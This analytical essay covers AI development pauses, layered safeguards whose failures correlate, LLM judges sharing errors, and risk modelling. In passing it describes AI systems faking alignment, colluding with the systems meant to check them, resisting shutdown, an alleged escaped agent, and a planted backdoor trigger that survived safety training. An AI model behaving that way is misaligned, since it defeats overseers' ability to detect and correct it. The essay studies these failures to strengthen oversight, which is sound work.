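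In November, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Amodei called this a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead.

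The net delay may be shorter. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay. This is a small example of stored progress. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. If they stay there, this could matter more than the six weeks.

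The critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The company had already told investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, about a delay of more than a month. It also released two new models on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

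In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He relies instead on a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, one company's restraint can make its rivals safer. But he also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field by being ahead, even though it has more influence over others.

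No public evidence shows that the pauses lowered the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced what they did, but whether the risk fell also depends on what they learned and how far their rivals advanced meanwhile. Product releases are a poor guide to rivals' progress, because a company may have trained a new model months before releasing it. Even if several companies slowed at about the same time, one pause may not have caused the others. The Hugging Face attack may have frightened them all, and Siegler notes that the White House was planning to vet advanced models before release. Evaluators inside several companies could look for a rival's influence by comparing the timing of training runs and the length of tests before and after that rival's pause.

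### Pauses, joint limits and binding rules

The three main ways to slow AI change different parts of the displacement example.

| Measure | Which developer is likely to be first | How safe the developers are | What could undo the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Shifts towards rivals | The pausing company may improve; rivals may copy it or rush | A close and careless rival |
| Verified joint limit | Stays about the same among members | All members have more time and feel less pressure | Cheating, or a strong developer outside the agreement |
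| Law binding all domestic developers | Stays about the same at home but may shift abroad | All domestic developers have more time, including unwilling ones | Weak enforcement, or a close foreign rival |

Joint limits require companies to trust one another or let somebody check that they comply. Amodei expects evaluators inside the companies to make voluntary coordination easier, but he says some useful forms of it are legally difficult and need government support. The evaluators will also learn how advanced each company is. In both race models, telling close rivals about one another's progress can increase the risk if small leads are decisive, and Amodei's description of American companies suggests they are close. Evaluators could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each company has kept to the limit.

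A law can bind companies that would never join an agreement. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety research. According to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

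The longer wait would slow every American company, but not Chinese ones. If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese developers didn't slow down, an American lead of 6 to 12 months would last between two and six generations of models. This is a rough calculation, since companies could do other useful work while they waited.

A law that briefly slows domestic developers could reduce the total risk even if it lets a foreign rival gain some ground. Suppose we add a foreign developer with a 10 per cent chance of being first and a 20 per cent failure risk. The two domestic developers share the other 90 per cent in the same proportions as before, so the total risk is 10.1 per cent. If the law lowers the domestic developers' failure risks to 3 and 9 per cent, the total falls unless the foreign developer's chance of being first rises above about 32 per cent.

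Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a short slowdown is not enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the related complaint that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

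Lifland's plan accepts some displacement in return for a better chance of a deal. In the first displacement example, a pause that led to a deal for a joint slowdown would lower the risk from 9 to 5.4 per cent, while one that failed to produce a deal would raise it to 12 per cent. If no deal were possible without the pause, the pause would need at least a 45 per cent chance of producing one to be worthwhile. If the careful developer resumed early enough to keep a 50 per cent chance of being first, a failed pause would raise the risk only to 10 per cent, and a 22 per cent chance of a deal would be enough.

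## Which technical safety work still helps when safeguards tend to fail together?

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but they could spend it on safeguards that fail in the same circumstances as the ones companies already have. Many researchers no longer expect any single technique to make powerful AI safe. They favour defence in depth, which layers several safeguards against the same harm so that a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail.

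In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai show how much the risk of every safeguard failing depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a company has ten safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the probability is 10 per cent, and nine of the ten safeguards add no protection.

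### How shared failures limit layered protection

Real safeguards fall between these extremes. Engineers often describe such cases with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component at once. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, this became the usual model for such failures because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

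If two layers each fail with probability q, then

probability that both fail ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)².

β × q is the chance that the shared cause disables both layers, and the squared term is the chance that both fail independently. If q and β are both 0.1, the total is 0.01 + 0.0081, or 0.0181. Adding layers reduces only the chance that they all fail independently.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
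|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

No number of further layers brings the probability below 1 per cent.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites earlier work that gives values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 for engineered systems. With a q of 0.1, the floor would be between 0.7 and 4 per cent. The paper also describes a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand times. Each component could fail 1.8 per cent of the time if failures were independent, but with realistic shared failures each has to fail less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

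Littlewood doubts that β, the shared fraction of failures, stays constant as components improve, because engineers might mostly remove the faults peculiar to one component and leave the shared ones. In the example, halving only the separate failures would cut each layer's failure rate from 10 to 5.5 per cent, but the two layers would still fail together 1.2 per cent of the time. β would rise from 10 to 18 per cent. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens.

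Components can also fail together without any single event that breaks them all. Littlewood describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. When two identical components face the same varying conditions and are otherwise independent,

probability that both fail = (average failure probability)² + variance of the failure probability across conditions.

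In the four-step example, the variance between hard and easy cases raises the chance that two given steps both occur from 11.6 to 19.4 per cent.

Littlewood's main result is that deliberately different designs can fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose that half of all conditions are hot and half are cold, and that one pump design fails 18 per cent of the time in heat and 2 per cent in cold. Two pumps of this design both fail 1.64 per cent of the time. If the second pump has the opposite weakness, both fail only 0.36 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for independent pumps with the same average failure rate. An AI developer would therefore want each new safeguard to be strongest where the existing ones are weakest.

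### When a weaker safeguard is the better choice

The value of an extra layer depends on how often it fails when the other layers have already failed.

Suppose a company's safety training fails 10 per cent of the time. The company could add an inspection tool that fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the training, so both would fail together 3 per cent of the time. Or it could add a second kind of training that fails only 5 per cent of the time, but always in cases where the first kind fails too, so both would fail together 5 per cent of the time.

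The second kind of training fails in half of the cases that get past the existing training, while the inspection tool fails in less than a third of them. The second kind of training looks six times as reliable as the tool when the company tests each alone, because most of its successes come in cases that were already safe.

However, an independent safeguard would be the worse choice if it failed more than half the time. And if the company planned to replace its existing training instead of adding to it, it should prefer a safeguard that fails 5 per cent of the time to one that fails 30 per cent.

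### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To find out which safeguards are likely to fail together, Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The others are:

- AI feedback, where an AI system rates another's behaviour according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that the system will do better than its supervisor.
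- Debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering, where researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification, where a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

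Dung and Mai considered each technique against seven failure modes, which are conditions where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Developers may be unwilling to pay the safety tax. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Systems may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or may collude with the systems that are supposed to check them. Narrow training may lead to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that some of the cheating experiments produced. Judging a piece of work may be about as hard as doing it. Finally, a system may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

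The table gives their ratings. "Yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
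| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai reached these ratings by argument rather than experiment. For example, they argue that human feedback is prone to fail with very capable systems because people can't accurately judge work they don't understand. Collusion between AI systems is less of a concern for this method, since only people do the rating. They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain".

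The cheap techniques overlap the most in how they fail. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure modes, largely because all three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities in pretraining. A company that used all three would have fewer independent safeguards than it seemed to have.

Some ratings in Dung and Mai's table don't match the explanations in their text. They rate iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they warn in the text that AI systems working on different parts of a task might deceive and collude. This mismatch is in both the 2025 preprint and the version published in 2026. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which would weaken their claim that having so few makes it one of the two most promising techniques on paper. They also rate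 Scientist AI as unclear on capability growth in the table but count capability growth as one of its failure modes in the text.

### The case for combining debate with representation engineering

Scientist AI and iterated amplification have high safety taxes, so Dung and Mai looked for a combination of techniques with lower ones. Debate might expose a system that is pretending to be aligned, since the opposing system has an incentive to point out the deception. Unlike debate, representation engineering doesn't depend on a human judge or on two AI systems not colluding. Between them, debate and representation engineering avoid almost every failure mode in the table.

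The exception is bad generalisation, to which both are prone. A debater might learn to be honest only in situations like those in training, and representation engineering might teach a model to hide deception better instead of giving it up. (In their discussion, Dung and Mai write as if only debate had this problem, but their ratings give it to both.)

One likely failure mode shared by two techniques can matter more than several unlikely ones. If there is a 20 per cent chance that systems generalise badly, and this always defeats both techniques, the pair fails at least 20 per cent of the time. A pair with five shared failure modes, each with a 1 per cent chance of arising, would fail from those causes only about 5 per cent of the time. Readers can't tell which pair is safer by counting the "Yes" ratings, because Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely each condition is or how often it defeats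 a technique.

A "No" doesn't always mean that the technique would help, either. Dung and Mai give representation engineering a "No" for collusion because collusion isn't relevant to how it works. Two colluding debaters would not break the technique, but it might not detect them. To back up debate, representation engineering would have to stop the harm after debate had failed, which is a stronger requirement than being unaffected by collusion.

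Debate is still unproven as a training method. The mathematical results in its favour rely on idealised assumptions, and Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that had been trained with it. They recommend research on whether developers can add debate to existing training methods, and whether a small amount of debate training would prevent early deception.

*SLMJury* (2026) found that when small language models debated how to judge answers, they never beat the strongest participant working alone. The best debate scored 87.0 per cent, compared with 87.8 per cent for its strongest member. These models were not trained to expose each other's deception in front of a person, so the result is only weak evidence against the proposal. It does suggest that putting two models in a discussion isn't enough to correct their mistakes.

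### Would companies use the safeguards that overlap least?

An independent safeguard does nothing if companies refuse to install it. In the earlier comparison, suppose the inspection tool has a high safety tax and the company uses it with probability a, while the second kind of training is cheap enough to use every time. With the inspection tool, the expected probability that nothing prevents the harm is

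10% × (1 − 0.7 × a).

The tool is the better investment only if a is above about 71 per cent. If a is 50 per cent, the risk is 6.5 per cent with the tool and 5 per cent with the training. Research that makes an independent technique cheaper can therefore be worth more than research that makes it more reliable. If the company used the tool half the time, cutting the tool's failure rate from 30 to 15 per cent would lower the risk to 5.75 per cent, while getting the company to use the existing version every time would lower it to 3 per cent.

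Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could develop expensive techniques, because they face less commercial pressure than private companies. They prefer Scientist AI to iterated amplification for this purpose, since it doesn't need people to break down every task and has no obvious limit on performance. But a safe public system wouldn't make private ones safe unless companies adopted it. Companies could keep their existing designs and use Scientist AI as a check on them, but they would still need to be willing to pay for the check and act on its warnings.

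### How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

Dung and Mai's ratings are predictions, and nobody has tried some of the techniques on powerful systems. There is more direct evidence about the important special case in which companies use AI models to rate or check other AI models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

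| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company. One model from Google and one from Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

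Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may be more likely to choose those. Part of the models' agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from a weakness the models share.

They also simulated job markets in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all of them, but when each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent were. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the result resembles the floor in the beta-factor model, where adding decision-makers eventually stops helping.

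Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also takes account of how confident models are in each answer:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement expected by chance depends on how accurate the two models are, so a pair doesn't score highly just because both models are often right. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

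They also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one case, a judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a more capable model from another family as 67 per cent. Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore not remove the bias.

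Similarity was also linked to smaller gains from weak-to-strong generalisation. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when its supervisor made different mistakes. So if models are becoming more alike, this technique may become less effective as well as less independent. Goel and colleagues warn that they found correlations and did not show that similarity causes these effects. Showing that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for this.

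### How many independent judges are in a panel?

A company might try to solve the problem by asking several models and following the majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this approach with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

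For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best member was right more often than the panel.

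All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. An average judge made about 325 errors, so the 51 shared errors were roughly 16 per cent of an average judge's total. This share is a crude counterpart to β and falls within the range Littlewood gives for engineered systems. It could be lower on questions with clear answers, because Kohli chose many items on which people disagree. He found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's poor performance.

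With layered protection, any one safeguard can prevent the harm, whereas a majority vote works only if most of the judges spot the danger. A company could instead let any one judge block a release, so that a dangerous system would get through only if every judge missed the danger. But at least one judge was wrong on 71 per cent of Kohli's items, so this rule could produce many false alarms.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ways to make the judges more independent. It reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors. Using different models helped somewhat, giving an average error correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in their random starting point.

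Different models can also fail together because they share a source of evidence, regardless of how developers trained them. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that models consulting the same corrupted database may all reach the same wrong conclusion. Giving each safeguard its own source of evidence may be easier than building a model that reasons differently.

Whatever combines the safeguards' results can fail too. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazards. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 attempts, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. A majority vote failed once in 90 attempts, so it protected against the weakest model but did not beat the best. If V is the chance that the voting software fails and M is the chance that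 at least two models do,

probability of system failure = V + (1 − V) × M.

Adding models can lower M but not V. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that if the voting software failed 5 per cent of the time, the panel would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. Nine chemicals are too few for precise estimates, but the formula applies to any set of safeguards that relies on one person or program to act on the results. OpenAI's alleged failure to stop a training run promptly after detecting an escaped agent would be an example of a failure at that step.

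These experiments are good evidence against treating several AI judges as independent safeguards. They are much weaker evidence on whether, for example, debate and representation engineering would fail together, because answering a question wrongly is different from failing to align a system. In a more relevant experiment, cited by Dung and Mai, researchers trained a model to misbehave whenever it saw a particular trigger. They then tried to remove the behaviour with human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail. The three methods together did not eliminate it. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment shows that the methods can fail together but not how often they would.

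### Choosing research by its effect on joint failures

The table compares research projects using the beta-factor example. The two layers start with a 1.81 per cent chance of failing together, and all the improvements are invented.

| Project | Probability that all layers fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a third layer with the same shared failures | 1.07% | 41% |
| Add eight such layers | 1.00% | 45% |
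| Halve each layer's separate failures | 1.20% | 34% |
| Halve the shared failures | 1.31% | 28% |
| Add an independent layer that fails 30% of the time | 0.54% | 70% |

With two layers, reducing separate failures lowers the risk slightly more than reducing shared ones. With ten, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared failures, so halving them halves the risk, while halving the separate failures barely reduces it. The weak independent layer cuts the risk by 70 per cent in both cases.

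If no independent layer exists, researchers have to work on the shared failures themselves. Bad generalisation is an obvious candidate, since Dung and Mai think every technique they considered except Scientist AI is prone to it. If researchers learned which kinds of training generalise safely, they could improve several layers at once. They might also find that none of the available kinds does, in which case companies would at least know not to rely on those layers.

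Researchers can measure some of the overlap between safeguards' failures by planting flaws in test systems. Suppose they plant 1,000 flaws and each of two safeguards misses 100. If the safeguards failed independently, about 10 flaws would get past both. If 50 actually do, a company that assumed independence would underestimate the chance of a flaw getting past both by a factor of five. Developers normally report how often each safeguard fails, but for layered protection they also need to report which cases it misses, so that others can check whether their own safeguards miss the same ones.

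Such tests can't reveal a shared failure that appears only in more capable systems. For this reason, Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, such as a method for training systems not to resist shutdown. Developers could switch to that method if resistance became a serious problem. This postpones most of the safety tax until there is evidence that the method is needed, but it works only if the evidence arrives early enough and the method is ready to use.

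## How should effort be divided when the causal structure is uncertain?

Nobody knows which of the steps towards an AI catastrophe share a cause and which cause one another. Developers can plant flaws to find out how often two safeguards fail together, but they can't learn this way what would happen if a government changed the law or a company built a better test. Funders and governments still have to divide their effort, and some researchers hope formal risk models will eventually help.

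### What current risk models can show

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, made an early attempt. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could produce it. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

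- It is possible for an AI to improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence.
- People build an AI that can do this.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

Barrett and Baum added interventions to the diagram, such as boards that review risky research and restrictions on what an AI can affect. They noted that the same intervention can both reduce and increase the risk. For example, enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but the enhanced people might also build unsafe AI. They gave no probabilities because they thought rigorous estimates would take far more research, so their diagram shows where people could intervene but not where intervening would help most.

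Researchers have since proposed two ways to add numbers. One is to model specific scenarios in detail. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, using four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues estimated each factor without AI, then estimated how it would change as AI systems scored better on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, and the researchers also tried using language models instead of experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

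The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join variables and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. It is meant to estimate whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold that calls for action, such as pausing a release. Murray and his colleagues also turn each of their scenarios into a Bayesian network, so the two proposals differ more in purpose than in mathematics.

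Contributors to both proposals compared them after a workshop with 22 experts. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), describes several problems that neither proposal has solved. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. In the four-step example, ignoring this kind of correlation underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

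Correlations are hard to include because their number grows quickly. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Someone has to estimate the correlation for each pair, usually with little data. Bayesian networks have a similar problem, because a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical reason to keep models small.

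An ordinary Bayesian network can't represent feedback between variables such as competitive pressure and skipped tests, because its arrows can't form a loop. A modeller can get round this by using separate variables for each month, so that skipped tests in March increase the pressure in April, but this adds many parameters.

### Why a good estimate of the risk may not help

A regulator deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release needs to know whether the total risk is above some limit, while a funder comparing interventions needs to know how each would change the risk. Jackson and her colleagues think these questions may require different models. A cautious overestimate can be useful for setting a limit, and a model with a badly wrong total may still rank the interventions correctly.

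In the example of the company whose tests and monitoring both fail, complacency and the difficulty of inspection imply the same 41 per cent risk. The company therefore could not use a more precise estimate of that risk to determine whether better tests would improve the monitoring.

The workshop paper recommends using several models and looking for interventions that rank highly in all of them. This is sensible if the models make different assumptions about causes. If they all treat the steps as independent, their agreement is weak evidence because they could all be wrong in the same way, just as nine similar AI judges provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

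Researchers also can't check the models against past AI catastrophes, since none has happened, but they can check parts of them. Some already run trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and could compare the results with a model's estimate for that step. This is easiest for cyberattacks, where researchers have a standard list of attackers' techniques. They have no equivalent list for the loss of control over AI, the main concern in Carlsmith's argument.

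### Why forecasts cannot identify the structure

A Bayesian network shows a modeller's causal assumptions but doesn't test them. If two steps tend to occur together, a network can fit the data perfectly with an arrow from one to the other, with the arrow reversed, or with a third factor pointing to both. Pearl's rules for predicting the effect of an intervention can't show which network is right, because using them requires a causal diagram to start from.

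Collecting more forecasts doesn't resolve the uncertainty about causal structure either. Carlsmith's six steps form 15 pairs, and in each pair the earlier step may or may not directly affect the later one. That allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768, patterns of direct links, not counting shared causes. His six probabilities are compatible with all of these patterns.

Measuring a suspected shared cause can help. In the company example, monitoring fails in 82 per cent of the futures where the tests fail and in 18 per cent of the others. Suppose that researchers studied many such companies and recorded how hard each one's systems were to inspect. If monitoring failed 90 per cent of the time where inspection was hard and 10 per cent of the time where it was easy, whatever the test results, the difficulty of inspection would explain the whole correlation. With half of the companies in each group,

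P(monitoring fails | do(tests fail)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

That is the same as the overall failure rate, so better tests would not improve monitoring. If the gap between 82 and 18 per cent remained among companies whose systems were equally hard to inspect, complacency would be a better explanation.

This method works only if researchers have measured every important shared cause, such as careless management, which could weaken both the tests and the monitoring. It also needs many cases, so researchers can use it for testing and monitoring but not for the disempowerment of humanity. Experiments avoid unmeasured causes by setting the earlier step directly, as the experiments on cheating did, but nobody can run such experiments on the later steps.

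For those steps, people have to rely on judgement. To assess an intervention such as strict regulation, they should ask experts to imagine today's world with the same companies and rivalries but with the regulation added, rather than a world that is more cautious in general.

### A rule for choosing under uncertainty

People can choose an intervention without knowing the structure by averaging its effect over the structures they find plausible:

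value = chance of success × average effect / cost.

An intervention's effect is how much it would reduce total risk if it succeeded. To find the average effect, one multiplies the effect under each causal structure by one's credence (degree of belief) in that structure and adds the results.

A hypothetical funder is choosing between upstream work to reduce competitive pressure and a better safeguard at a single step. The steps may share a cause, or they may be directly linked so that the improvement carries over to later steps, which makes the safeguard more useful. They may also have a harmful link, where the safeguard encourages companies to deploy AI so widely that the total risk rises.

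| | Credence | Upstream work | Single-step work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 0.5 | 40% reduction | 10% reduction |
| Helpful direct link | 0.3 | 20% reduction | 30% reduction |
| Harmful direct link | 0.2 | 20% reduction | 15% increase |
| Average reduction | | 30% | 11% |
| Chance of success | | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Expected reduction | | 6.0% | 6.6% |

If the two projects cost the same, the safeguard is slightly better, at 6.6 against 6.0 for upstream work. But upstream work would be better if it cost a tenth less, if its chance of success were 0.23 instead of 0.2, or if four points of credence moved from the helpful link to the shared cause. Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely enough to prefer the safeguard on so small a difference.

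The calculation is still useful because leaving out a factor can cause a much larger mistake. A funder who ignored the chance of success would think upstream work nearly three times as good as the safeguard. A funder who was certain of the helpful link would expect an 18 per cent reduction from the safeguard and only 4 per cent from upstream work.

The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same under every structure. This may overstate the safeguard's benefit, because companies may be most eager to adopt it where it lets them deploy more. Suppose its chance of success is 0.6 if there is a shared cause, 0.5 if the link is helpful and 0.75 if the link is harmful. The average is still 0.6, but the expected reduction falls from 6.6 to about 5.3 per cent, which is less than upstream work achieves. When the chance of success varies like this, one should multiply it by the effect under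 each structure before averaging.

Comparing the percentages also requires the total risk to start at the same level under all three structures. If it doesn't, the funder should compare reductions in percentage points, because halving a large risk reduces the chance of catastrophe more than halving a small one does.

### How much is it worth to learn the structure?

If the funder could learn the structure before choosing, it would pay for upstream work if there was a shared cause or a harmful link, and for the safeguard if the link was helpful. The expected reduction would be

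0.5 × 8% + 0.3 × 18% + 0.2 × 4% = 10.2%,

compared with 6.6 per cent without the information. In this example, research that identified the structure would add more than half as much again to what the money achieved, without making any AI system safer by itself.

A study that revealed only whether the link was harmful could provide most of this benefit. The funder would choose upstream work if the link was harmful and the safeguard if it wasn't, for an expected reduction of 9.2 per cent. Finding out whether companies respond to a safeguard by taking more risks may also be easier than working out how all the steps are connected.

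Research of this kind is worth funding only if its answer could change the decision. If upstream work had no chance of success, the funder would choose the safeguard whether there was a shared cause or a helpful link. The funder would need to know only whether the link was so harmful that doing nothing would be better. A two-year study is also of little use if companies will make the important decisions in six months.

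### When to split the budget

Uncertainty about the causal structure alone doesn't justify splitting the money. If each dollar given to a project reduced risk as much as the one before, a funder who wanted the largest expected reduction in risk would give everything to the project with the higher expected reduction per dollar, even if the difference were small.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues nevertheless recommend that people who want to prevent human extinction usually spend significant amounts on all three layers of defence: prevention (stopping a catastrophe from starting), response (stopping it from becoming global) and resilience (making sure some people survive and can rebuild). Diminishing returns are one reason to follow this advice. Suppose that the first $10 million spent on a layer halves the chance that a threat gets past it, and the next $10 million cuts the remaining chance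 by a quarter. Spending $20 million on one layer leaves 37.5 per cent of the original risk, while spending $10 million on each of two layers leaves 25 per cent.

For AI, prevention could mean not building a dangerous system, and response could mean detecting and shutting down one that has begun to do harm. Resilience is probably less promising. Stored food and remote settlements could help people outlast an AI-designed pandemic, but a hostile superintelligence could search for the survivors. A funder mainly worried about such a system could reasonably spend much less on resilience than the general advice suggests.

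Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues also recommend working on the underlying risk factors that weaken several layers of defence at once. But they point out that governments may fail to adopt even a good policy if each hopes that others will bear the burden.

### Plans that depend on how humanity survives

Instead of dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide up the ways of avoiding it, any one of which is enough:

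- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

These possibilities call for different work. If AI progress hits a technical plateau, avoiding extinction takes little effort. Someone who expects alignment to save humanity should support alignment research, and perhaps also legal rights for AI systems, which would give those systems less reason to fight people. Relying on oversight requires better monitoring and a serious effort to prevent accidents.

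A bad accident might persuade the world to adopt a ban, so people who put their hopes in a ban have a reason to be less enthusiastic about preventing accidents. But preventing an accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, so Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They suggest preparing to use accidents and near accidents to win support for a ban.

The disagreement also affects regulation. A government can require companies to get a licence before releasing a system, or let them release it and make them liable for any damage. Cappelen et al. think that people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer liability, because it is less likely to prevent the accidents that could lead to a ban. Basing policy on this reasoning would be dangerous if the first serious accident might be irrecoverable.

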